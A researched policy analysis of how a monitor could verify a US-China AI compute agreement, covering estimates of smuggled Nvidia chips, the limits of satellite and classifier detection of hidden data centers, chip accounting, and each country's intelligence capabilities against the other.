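### Counting smuggled chips

Smuggling is a useful test of how much a monitor can see because it leaves evidence in several countries. Legal sales leave the most evidence because exporters have to apply for licenses. In November 2026 a congressional chairman made license application information for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips public (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Smugglers avoid the licensing system, and some label their shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security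 Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Customs data then show, at best, that the chips entered a third country, and the rest has to come from company records.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how the two kinds of record can be used together. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or may be in storage or at uncounted sites. In written testimony to the Senate in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and that no company alone could stop smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). At the hearing, he accepted that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026,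 *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses such cases to produce a national estimate. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of outcomes. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, starting either from chips that left legitimate supply chains, as alleged in indictments and news investigations, or from the sellers of smuggled chips inside China.

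| Input or result | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|
| Chips allegedly diverted or missing by the end of 2025 | About 282,000 H100-equivalents |
| Accuracy of those reports | 80% (61–94%) |
| Share of smuggling that comes to light | 25% (10–80%) |
| **Total from diversion** | **530,000 (180,000–1.6 million)** |
| Sellers in China | 38–150 in 2024; 20–200 in 2025 |
| Chips per seller per year | Generally 204–12,000 |
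| Share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers | 82% (57–96%) |
| **Total from resale** | **700,000 (230,000–2.3 million)** |
| **Combined total** | **660,000 (290,000–1.6 million)** |

Single figures are medians. Ranges are 90 percent intervals, except for chips per seller, which is 95 percent.

The third row matters most. If three quarters of the alleged Supermicro diversions reached China, along with half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all of the chips in the smaller cases, the total is about 150,000 H100-equivalents after a 20 percent allowance for bad reporting. If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the true total is 600,000. If a tenth does, it is 1.5 million, and if 80 percent does, it is 190,000. This share, which nobody can measure, accounts for almost the whole width of Epoch's range for diversion. Epoch based its 25 percent figure partly on detection rates for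 tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range for this input inconsistently, as 10 to 80 percent in the text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.

Epoch averaged the simulated totals from the two estimates, which made the combined range narrower than either original range. Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the estimates have different errors, and these two share some cases. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

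Other estimates are similar. CNAS put the figure at around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, based partly on 132 listings for banned chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Their agreement is weak evidence because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

Epoch's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is more than all the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 (about 900,000 H100-equivalents). A monitor estimating China's total stock would therefore be less sure about smuggled chips than about domestic ones, even though American companies designed the smuggled chips and sold them through countries with courts and a working press.

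The evidence might also get worse under a compute agreement. Chinese sellers advertise banned Nvidia chips because selling them is legal in China. If an agreement required Beijing to outlaw these sales, sellers would stop advertising even if they kept selling, and most of the evidence for the resale estimate would be lost.

### Does AI make human sources more important?

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan (2026) argues that human spies are not outdated, even though technical collection has improved greatly. Mulligan is a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, including as a case officer recruiting and handling agents.

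One argument for human sources is that AI makes satellite images, interception and analysis cheap for everyone, so these tools give an agency less of an advantage over its rivals, and sources that are hard to copy become more valuable. Human sources can also provide information that technology can't, such as leaders' intentions and files on computers with no outside connection.

Mulligan also expects AI to flood electronic channels with falsehoods. If a country's security service added ten fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting, an eavesdropper could record them all without knowing which to believe. An agent who knew that a real call had taken place could pick it out. If AI weakens encryption or makes electronic messages untrustworthy, old methods such as leaving a package at an agreed spot will be safer ways to communicate.

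The point about competition matters less for an agreement than for a spy agency, because verification doesn't require one side to see better than the other. If AI gives both governments better image analysis, each can check the other more thoroughly. The point about fake messages applies to agreements as well. A party that wanted to hide a cluster could fill its own networks with false emails about it, and only an insider could tell which were real.

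The same technology makes insiders harder to reach. Mulligan describes cameras outside the homes of suspected intelligence officers, small drones that could follow them, and software that can search years of stored footage for unusual patterns. Following one officer used to take a team of people, which few services could afford. Mulligan notes that no service can investigate everyone who drops a paper cup in the street, but it can investigate every cup a known spy drops. He concludes that intelligence officers will need better cover.

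He also concedes that human sources could become fewer even as each becomes more valuable. That is a weakness for checking an agreement, because a monitor looking for hidden data centers needs a reasonable chance that someone at each site will talk, so the number of sources matters more than the value of any one. China has broken up American spy networks before, and engineers who sleep at work without their phones have few chances to meet outsiders. AI probably makes it harder to recruit people inside such projects, while people who travel or have left remain easier to approach. Mulligan adds that many who work on AI are troubled by its dangers, which could give some of them a motive to talk other than money.

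A language model could also help an official with an impressive title but no real access invent consistent reports for years. False reports of a hidden cluster could cause a crisis between the parties, but they are easier to check than false reports about intentions. Someone who reports a 200-megawatt data center has to say where it is, and analysts can then look for its cooling equipment and power supply in satellite images. Such a report is harder to check if the supposed site is underground or inside a factory that already uses that much power.

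### News that comes late and proof that stays secret

Information from people and intercepts tends to reach the public slowly. Nvidia and Supermicro had doubts about the order for Thailand by February 2024, but prosecutors brought charges only in March 2026. The Shenzhen prototype took most of a year to become public. Governments often know sooner. In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI notes, the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments long before the indictment. But a forbidden 100-day training run could finish before a report like the one on the Shenzhen prototype appeared. This kind of intelligence is better suited to finding factories and long-running programs than to stopping a single run.

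Agencies also hesitate to use what they know, because a detailed accusation can reveal its source, and the other side can then find the agent or close the gap in its network. The New York Times withheld technical details of Shotgiant at the Obama administration's request. The public therefore often can't tell whether a government is hiding its evidence or has none. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee urged the government, in an unclassified report, to block Huawei's acquisitions and mergers in the United States. The report cited no evidence confirming the suspected ties to the Chinese government, although the NSA had been reading Huawei's email for more than three years.

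Secrecy can also hurt a party that has done nothing wrong. When the operation became public, Huawei's spokesman Bill Plummer argued that if the NSA had been inside the company's network, it must know that Huawei was independent and should say so publicly. The NSA's spokeswoman declined to discuss specific operations.

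## How large a data center could stay hidden?

Analysts knew where Horinger, Colossus 2 and the Ajman site were before they studied images of them, because news reports, permits or the owners' announcements had revealed the locations. Measuring a known site takes a few sharp images and a model of its cooling equipment, but a monitor without such information about an undeclared data center would first have to find it among a huge number of ordinary buildings.

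A government could afford satellite images of all of China. At $15 per square kilometer, the bottom of the commercial price range, one high-resolution pass over the country's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million, and much of that land is empty. Deciding which buildings to examine more closely is harder, and the difficulty depends mostly on the size of the hidden data center.

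### Why the trail fades below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of four sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. They asked what would set each one apart from its neighbors if the owner made no effort to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outdoors | Compared with other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | As below, on a much larger scale | Stands out |
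| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Odd for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few condenser units | Nothing distinctive |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. It must shed about 10 megawatts of heat, and cooling towers become economical at 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. An array of tall towers beside a building a ninth of that size therefore looks out of place. A free Sentinel-2 image would cover the building with 20 pixels, enough to notice a new roof. A commercial image at 50 centimeters would cover it with 8,000 pixels and also show the towers.

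Data centers with 1,000 H100-equivalents typically use air-cooled chillers, as do many hospitals and mid-sized offices. A data center with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container and uses the same kind of cooling units as an ordinary shop. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioners of this type, so an analyst could not identify the data center by its cooling units.

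Smaller data centers are also harder to detect from their electricity use. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out to a utility, but a 100-kilowatt load blends in with those of millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Both counts are probably too low, since they miss many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Even with a complete list of the large ones, a monitor would still have to determine which of those hundreds of buildings contain AI chips.

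The 10-megawatt threshold is less certain than it looks. The building statistics are American and date from 2018, and a Chinese industrial suburb may have a different mix of rooftops. Operators also don't always choose cooling towers, and even Colossus 2 has air-cooled chillers.

More importantly, the 10-megawatt line is based on heat, not computing power. Ten megawatts can power about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio and nearly 12,000 at Colossus 2's, and the number usually rises as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 41,000 after three years of upgrades and look much the same from above.

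The discussion so far assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. If a state hid one, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a data center of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end would be difficult to hide. They say that they investigated concealment only lightly and that the uncertainty is large. Teague and colleagues judge underwater data centers a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, but see some remaining risk.

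### A classifier that missed four

Much of the case for a 10-megawatt threshold comes from one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

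Four misses are too few to establish a threshold. The sample evidently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range, and 10 megawatts is only a convenient round number for the threshold.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites it covers. If there were 20, a program that misses one large data center in seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding them all. If there were 100, the same 5 percent threshold would imply a true miss rate below about 3 percent. Any such test also has to use known data centers, and a state hiding one would try to make it look different from those.

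Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open-source analysis. They read it as proof that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected, not that smaller sites are safe from detection. A government with better images and more analysts might detect 3-megawatt sites.

### A hundred false alarms

A monitor needs to know what share of real data centers a program finds and how often it flags the wrong building. In a large search, the rate of wrong flags can matter more.

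Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor screens 10,000 buildings, 10 of which are undeclared data centers. The first check catches 90 percent of the undeclared data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. A second check, such as a thermal image taken at night, has the same two rates when applied to the flagged buildings.

| | Undeclared data centers | Other buildings |
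|---|---|---|
| Screened | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged by the program | 9 | About 100 |
| Still suspect after a second check | About 8 | About 1 |

After the first pass, only 9 of the 109 flagged buildings are hidden data centers, so a government that made an accusation over every flagged building would be wrong about 11 times out of 12. It would get the same 100 false alarms from a state that had hidden nothing. For real finds to outnumber false ones in this example, the error rate would have to fall below 0.09 percent.

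The second check seems to solve the problem, but only because the example assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to the program's, and in practice they would often be related. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, could fool both checks for the same reason. If 30 of the 100 false alarms were mines or ordinary data centers that fooled both, the monitor would have about 8 real sites among 39 suspects and would need another kind of evidence, such as a customer list or an insider, to identify the real ones. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help with a short list, but someone has to place them close to the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

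Small data centers are much harder to find because a monitor looking for 1-megawatt sites has to screen far more buildings. The screening program also mistakes more of these buildings for data centers, since hospitals and supermarkets have the same chillers. Even at a 1 percent error rate, screening a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms.

### Several weak searches at once

Wasil and colleagues argued that several imperfect methods can cover one another's gaps, and a simple formula shows how much that helps. The chance that at least one of them works is one minus the chance that all of them fail, and if they fail independently that is the product of their miss rates:

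chance of detection = 1 − (m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄)

In another example with invented numbers, satellite images miss a hidden site 50 percent of the time, heat and electricity data 70 percent, human sources 80 percent and chip records 60 percent. Multiplying these rates gives a 17 percent chance that all four methods miss the site. The monitor therefore finds it 83 percent of the time, although no single method finds it more than 50 percent of the time.

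Now suppose that half of all cheating states are careless and half are careful. The miss rates below have the same averages as before.

| Method | Average | Careless state | Careful state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Heat and electricity | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Human sources | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Chip records | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| All four miss | 17% if independent | 1% | 66% |

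The monitor catches the careless state almost every time but the careful one only about a third of the time. On average across both, it finds 67 percent of hidden sites. The formula's estimate of 83 percent was too high because all four methods tend to fail together when the state is careful.

The real figure could be worse than the average suggests, because a state that would attempt a secret data center under an agreement is probably not a careless one. Nobody has published measured miss rates for any of these methods against a state that was trying to hide something, so there is no public evidence that layered monitoring would catch a cheater with, say, 95 percent confidence.

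### How small a cluster would matter?

Whether a monitor needs to find a 1-megawatt site depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten collected proposed limits on the computation used in a single training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25 operations. Aguirre proposes 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues. The strictest of these limits, 10^24, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

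An H100 that sustains a third of its peak speed takes about 350,000 days to perform 10^25 operations, as calculated earlier. The size of a cluster that could break each limit in 100 days follows from that:

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 350 | 0.35 MW |
| 10^25 operations | 3,500 | 3.5 MW |
| 10^27 operations | 350,000 | 350 MW |

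To break the loosest limit in 100 days, a state would need a site larger than Horinger, but to break the strictest it would need no more power than a supermarket uses. Strict limits are therefore much harder to verify by searching for buildings, although they may be the ones that people worried about AI most want. A state could also use a smaller site by training for longer. The 10^27 run would need about 96,000 chips over a full year, instead of 350,000 over 100 days.

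A state might not need a single large site, because distributed training can split one run among clusters in different places that exchange updates over a network. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, using its own high-capacity connections. In a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one with 100,000. They argue that even if this cost 30 percent more, a state set on breaking an agreement could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. They think a state could probably hide a site that size, though they report no test of this.

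Splitting a cluster also gives a monitor more chances to find part of it. A monitor with an independent 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites would find at least one 88 percent of the time. That figure drops toward 10 percent if the same people build all 20 in the same way, since whatever hides one also hides the rest. A monitor that found one 6-megawatt site might not be able to show that it was part of anything larger.

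MIRI's draft agreement would require states to register any cluster above 16 H100s, which draw less power than a few American homes use at their peak. Satellites won't find a cluster that small, so MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) assumes the parties will locate nearly all existing chips when the agreement starts. It relies on whistleblowers and inspections to expose a secret network, which would need technicians at tens of thousands of places. The argument about technicians is good, but a monitor acting without the other side's consent could use only the whistleblowers.

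### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centers, because small sites are hard to detect and chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote, AI used less than 20 percent of data center electricity, so a rule covering every large data center would catch many irrelevant ones, including classified government sites that no state would willingly open. Fewer than 20 fabs make the chips, while there are hundreds of large data centers. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor construction.

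Their version of chip tracking needs cooperation. Inspectors would count the existing chips, then use cameras or security features in the chips to check that none had moved. Without consent, a monitor has to work from sales records and production estimates, and Koopmanschap and Barten show how much it can learn from them.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It assigned about 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could therefore contain at most about a million chips.

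A single building with a million H100-equivalents would need about a gigawatt at today's typical efficiency, and satellites would find it. The cap is more useful as a limit on total hidden computing capacity across all sites. A million chips could be split among 100 sites of 10,000, each at the edge of what satellites can find.

The cap is not firm, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI has looked only for the largest facilities, and has matched only about 15 percent of the world's chips, or 3 million, to particular sites. It warned, as 404 Media reported, that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Megaspeed's missing 50,000 processors had an owner on paper the whole time. A government could also use chips that its own companies had bought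 openly, and the accounts would still show all of them as traced.

The accounts are weakest for China. Smuggled chips make up about a third of the country's computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate, which is very uncertain. Huawei's own chips are a separate source of error. Outsiders estimate that Huawei had sold roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. If it had sold 20 percent more than that, the uncounted chips could fill 18 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

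Chip accounts and images complement each other, because the accounts limit how much computing capacity a state could hide in total and the images limit how much of it could be in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a monitor could follow every new chip from the fab onward, it would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. The amount a state could hide would then depend on how many chips it had set aside beforehand.

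### Chips set aside before a deal

The most explicit public estimate of how much computing power could stay hidden comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. *AI 2040* describes a plan in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and check each other's large data centers. The supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

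That is an 80 percent confidence interval. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement takes effect, and that both China's diversion and the United States' monitoring under the plan are competent. The estimate applies to the moment the agreement begins, so it leaves out anything the monitor might learn later. "Unambiguous" is a demanding standard, since American officials might have strong suspicions long before they had proof.

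In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The team's median was about 1.5 million, before accounting for detection. In the branch where China cheats, the secret project has about 500,000. The same percentages of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips.

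Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized the plan, say about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that states could declare. The remaining 1 percent is inside the team's interval but is not independent support for it. Smuggling offers a better comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about 3 percent of the 20.2 million chips if those were as fast as an H100 on average. That is more than twice the interval's upper limit of 1.4 percent. But the smugglers had several years, no agreement was in force, and they left enough evidence for indictments. The comparison suggests that 1.4 percent is not an unreasonably high upper limit, at least for a state that started early.

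The team presents its figure as tentative. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) wrote that many of the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remained substantially uncertain. Larsen thinks more work could improve the analysis a good deal.

Critics of the scenario mostly argue that a diversion that goes unnoticed at the start can still come to light later. One critic, who would prefer an agreement that dismantles the AI chip supply chain, put the chance that espionage would uncover a secret project under such an agreement at over 70 percent. The critic also argued that most of the hidden chips would fail within about five years and that the project couldn't replace them. The 70 percent is a personal guess, but it doesn't require exceptional intelligence work. A 20 percent chance of exposure each year, independent from one year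 to the next, gives a 67 percent chance over five years.

The scenario's replies to readers partly agree. They say that a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be found even with present methods, though they express less confidence in this than in detection by 2040. They expect reliable lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing their secrets by 2040. Neither exists yet in a form that two rival governments would trust.

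They also doubt that a project of that size would make much progress, because it would have about one four-hundredth of the world's computing power, or one two-hundredth of what the scenario devotes to AI research. But 500,000 H100-equivalents could still perform 10^27 operations, the loosest limit in any of the proposals above, in about 70 days. A monitor with a 20 percent chance of finding the cluster each year would have only about a 4 percent chance of finding it in that time, unless it had already noticed the chips leaving or the building going up.

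## What can the United States see in China, and China in the United States?

In the last example, the chance of finding a hidden cluster in a given year was 20 percent. That chance would probably differ between an American agency searching China and a Chinese agency searching the United States. The two countries are about the same size, so satellites have a similar area to cover, but the other methods work much better for one country than for the other.

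| Method | Documented | Inferred | Better placed to check the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Over 510 Chinese intelligence satellites; over 200 American satellites launched in recent years | American government images are sharper | United States, slightly |
| Signals and cyber | NSA inside Huawei by 2010; Chinese hackers in US phone companies and a power utility | Either side's present access to AI companies | Unclear |
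| Human sources | Loss of CIA agents from 2010 to 2012; insider thefts from US and allied chip firms | The number of agents either side has now | China |
| Open information | US permits, filings and press; few Chinese equivalents | How much Chinese capacity leaves no public trace | China, by far |
| Third countries | Taiwan and South Korea make most parts of American AI chips | How much allies tell Washington | United States |

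### Satellites

China has more than 510 satellites that can collect intelligence, with optical, multispectral, radar and radio-frequency sensors, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). The U.S. government publishes no matching figure for its own satellites. The United States has operated optical, radar and signals intelligence satellites since the Cold War, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026). The National Reconnaissance Office (2026) announced in April that it had launched more than 200 satellites over the past few years, many of them for a new network of small satellites. *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the network's 16th launch was on December 5.

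Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute counts 643 American satellites, up from 298 in 2018, according to the Taiwanese site yam News. His total includes weather satellites and others not used for reconnaissance, so it can't be compared with China's 510. Harrison also thinks the growth of China's fleet has slowed, which fits the official figures. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported this year that the Chinese fleet had tripled since 2018, but an earlier Pentagon report found that it had already tripled by January 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

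Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon of the Space Force calls China's satellite fleet the "second-best remote sensing architecture in the world" (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *China's Growing Armada Of Spy Satellites*). An American think tank puts China ahead in reconnaissance (Kong, 2026, *China leads in GPS-style, reconnaissance and anti-satellite abilities, US report says*). Neither ranking measures the ability to monitor data centers. Gagnon said that China designed its satellites to track American ships and aircraft in the Pacific. Tracking moving targets requires frequent observation, while an analyst can measure a data center from a handful of sharp images.

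China's focus on the Pacific doesn't protect American sites, however. Most imaging satellites fly in low orbits that cross nearly the whole Earth, so one used to look for aircraft carriers near the Philippines can also photograph Memphis. Whether it does depends on China's priorities. Satellites in geostationary orbit stay over one region. Yaogan-41, an optical satellite that China launched into this orbit in December 2023, can watch the western Pacific continuously but cannot view the United States. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that it could make out objects about the size of a car, which would be enough to follow construction at a Taiwanese fab but not to count its cooling fans.

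The clearest public clue to the resolution of American government satellite images is a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site that Donald Trump posted in August 2019. Outside analysts judged its resolution to be about 10 centimeters. A one-meter chiller fan would be 10 pixels wide in such an image, compared with two pixels in a commercial image with 50-centimeter resolution. Some analysts believe that China's Gaofen-11 satellites come close to this, but they infer it from the size of the satellites' optics and from Chinese publications.

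An American lead in image resolution would add little to estimates of a data center's power use. Once an analyst can count and measure the cooling fans, the remaining uncertainty comes from how the operator runs the equipment and how full the halls are. Images at 30-centimeter resolution already provide most of the information that optical images can.

The American network can also look at sites often. It made more than 400,000 "collections" in 2025, or about 1,100 a day worldwide. The NRO hasn't publicly defined the term, but if each collection is a look at one site and 2 percent went to Chinese data centers, those 8,000 looks would be enough to cover 1,000 sites eight times each that year. Epoch AI's whole file on Horinger has only seven sharp images.

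China may already be ahead in commercial satellite imagery. *Gold Rush* (Bingen, Gauthier and Chang, 2024) ranked commercial providers for CSIS and its partners on measures such as resolution, revisit time and capacity. Chinese companies won five gold medals and American companies four, according to Payload's *US Second To China in Commercial Remote Sensing Ranking*. CSIS has found Chinese leads in optical images, one band of radar and long-wave infrared, according to Defense Daily's *CSIS Report Notes Chinese ‘Commercial’ Remote Sensing Leads in Some Areas*. Objects near everyday temperatures radiate most strongly in long-wave infrared, so it is better suited to observing warm roofs and chillers than gas turbines. The rankings leave out government satellites, where the United States probably has its advantage.

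Chinese companies also plan to respond to requests faster. The state-owned group CASIC intends to have 300 satellites in very low orbits by 2030 that can take half-meter images and respond within 10 to 15 minutes of a request, according to *DIA’s Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026). Karabashian's company is selling a competing American network, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but the figures come from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

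On June 1, 2026, the Chinese company Chang Guang Satellite published detailed images of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters in California, taken by its Jilin-1 satellites. The US government had sanctioned the company for allegedly helping Iran. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a spokesman who called the release "routine satellite news", and the company regularly posts pictures of mines, stadiums and volcanoes. The images reveal nothing about computing power, since Nvidia designs chips at its headquarters and other companies make them elsewhere. They do show that sanctions on a satellite company don't stop it from photographing American sites. A Chinese brokerage came much closer to verification when it used the same satellites to follow construction at Micron's fabs in Idaho and New York.

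China routinely completes a 100-megawatt data center in less than 12 months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis study by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026). The usual time is 18 to 30 months, so an American monitor would have less warning of a new Chinese site than a Chinese monitor would have of most American ones, and better satellite cameras can't fix that. Some American sites are exceptions. xAI fitted out the first phase of Colossus 1 inside an old factory in about four months.

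Either side could also try to blind the other's satellites. According to the Space Force, China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors. In February, Trevithick and Altman noted that the United States had acknowledged only ground-based jammers, but in September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink disclosed that it had also deployed weapons in space. Using any of these over a data center would draw attention to the site.

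The United States and China can check known sites about equally well. The United States probably has better satellites overall, but public evidence supports only a small advantage for this work, because both countries can get the images it requires.

### Signals and cyber

The best-documented American operation is still the NSA's access to Huawei. Beijing has since made further accusations. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps China's official time. Washington doesn't normally confirm or deny such claims, and they prove little about AI.

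In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy, and that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to explain how the government knew. If the claim is right, American intelligence identified the type of chip, the user and the approximate place, and a satellite could not have identified the chip type or the user. The information might have come from intercepted messages, a person or a supplier. The government published no evidence, and the claim might be wrong.

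More is publicly known about Chinese intrusions into American networks. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, whose department controls chip exports. In 2024 American officials disclosed that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had entered the networks of major phone companies, and the White House later said at least nine companies were affected. The hackers obtained call records and, in some cases, reached the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. China denies responsibility for these operations.

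Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, has entered power, water and transport networks. According to the security firm Dragos, the group spent more than 300 days inside the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and took data about the layout of the grid. American agencies believe the group is preparing for sabotage in a crisis. The same access could help China monitor fabs and data centers, because utilities hold their customers' meter readings. No public evidence shows that Chinese hackers have used it this way.

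The United States has roughly 3,000 utilities, so a hacker would have to enter many networks to get the electricity use of every large data center. In China, two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver most of the electricity. American hackers with lasting access to both could, in principle, find nearly every large, steady load on China's public grid. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether they have that access.

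Evidence about attacks on AI data centers is thin. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, learned of one case in which attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data center, but the public version doesn't identify the attackers. They also concluded that neither the AI companies nor their data centers could protect models against theft by a state. OpenAI replied that the claims about its own security appeared outdated. The report was about theft and sabotage rather than monitoring, so it is only an inference that an attacker able to steal a model could probably also learn how many chips had trained it.

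The public record is biased, which makes the comparison harder. American companies and agencies often disclose Chinese intrusions, partly because investors, customers and Congress demand it. Chinese organizations rarely disclose American ones, and leaks about American operations as large as Snowden's are unusual. The longer list of Chinese operations may therefore reflect American openness more than Chinese skill. Beyond the Horizon ISSG's *Pentagon Report*, a summary of the Pentagon's latest assessment, lists theft of intellectual property and preparation for attacks among China's cyber activities, and Chinese officials make similar charges against the United States. Both countries have shown that they can get into the other's important networks and stay there for months or years. The public evidence doesn't establish which country would learn more about the other's chips.

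### Human sources

From late 2010 to the end of 2012, China dismantled much of the CIA's network of agents in the country. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen of the agency's sources and imprisoned others, 18 to 20 people in all. According to the newspaper, the Chinese shot one source in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building.

American investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a traitor, and others thought China had broken the system the agents used to send messages. Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that the system was a large part of the problem, because Chinese officers who got into a version meant for new and untested sources could then reach the main one. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to pass secrets to China and received a 19-year sentence. The public case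 against him didn't establish that he caused the deaths. Both explanations may be partly right.

William Burns, then the CIA's director, said in 2023 that the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network of sources in China. It has also recruited publicly. In October 2024 it published instructions in Mandarin for contacting it safely over the internet. It released two Mandarin videos aimed at Chinese officials in May 2025 and another aimed at military officers in February 2026. These efforts show that the CIA wants more sources in China, but not how many it has gained, and none of the videos was aimed at chip engineers. Officials know about decisions that satellites can't photograph, but a technician is more likely to reveal a hidden data center.

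On the Chinese side, most public cases in the chip industry involve employees who took documents to a new employer or their own company. It is often unclear whether an intelligence service had recruited them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips, its data centers and the software that joins the chips into one large computer, while setting up an AI company in China. Prosecutors argued that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, among others. Files like these would help a monitor estimate the number of chips in a Google building from its power use in megawatts. Nothing public shows that anyone in China used them in that way.

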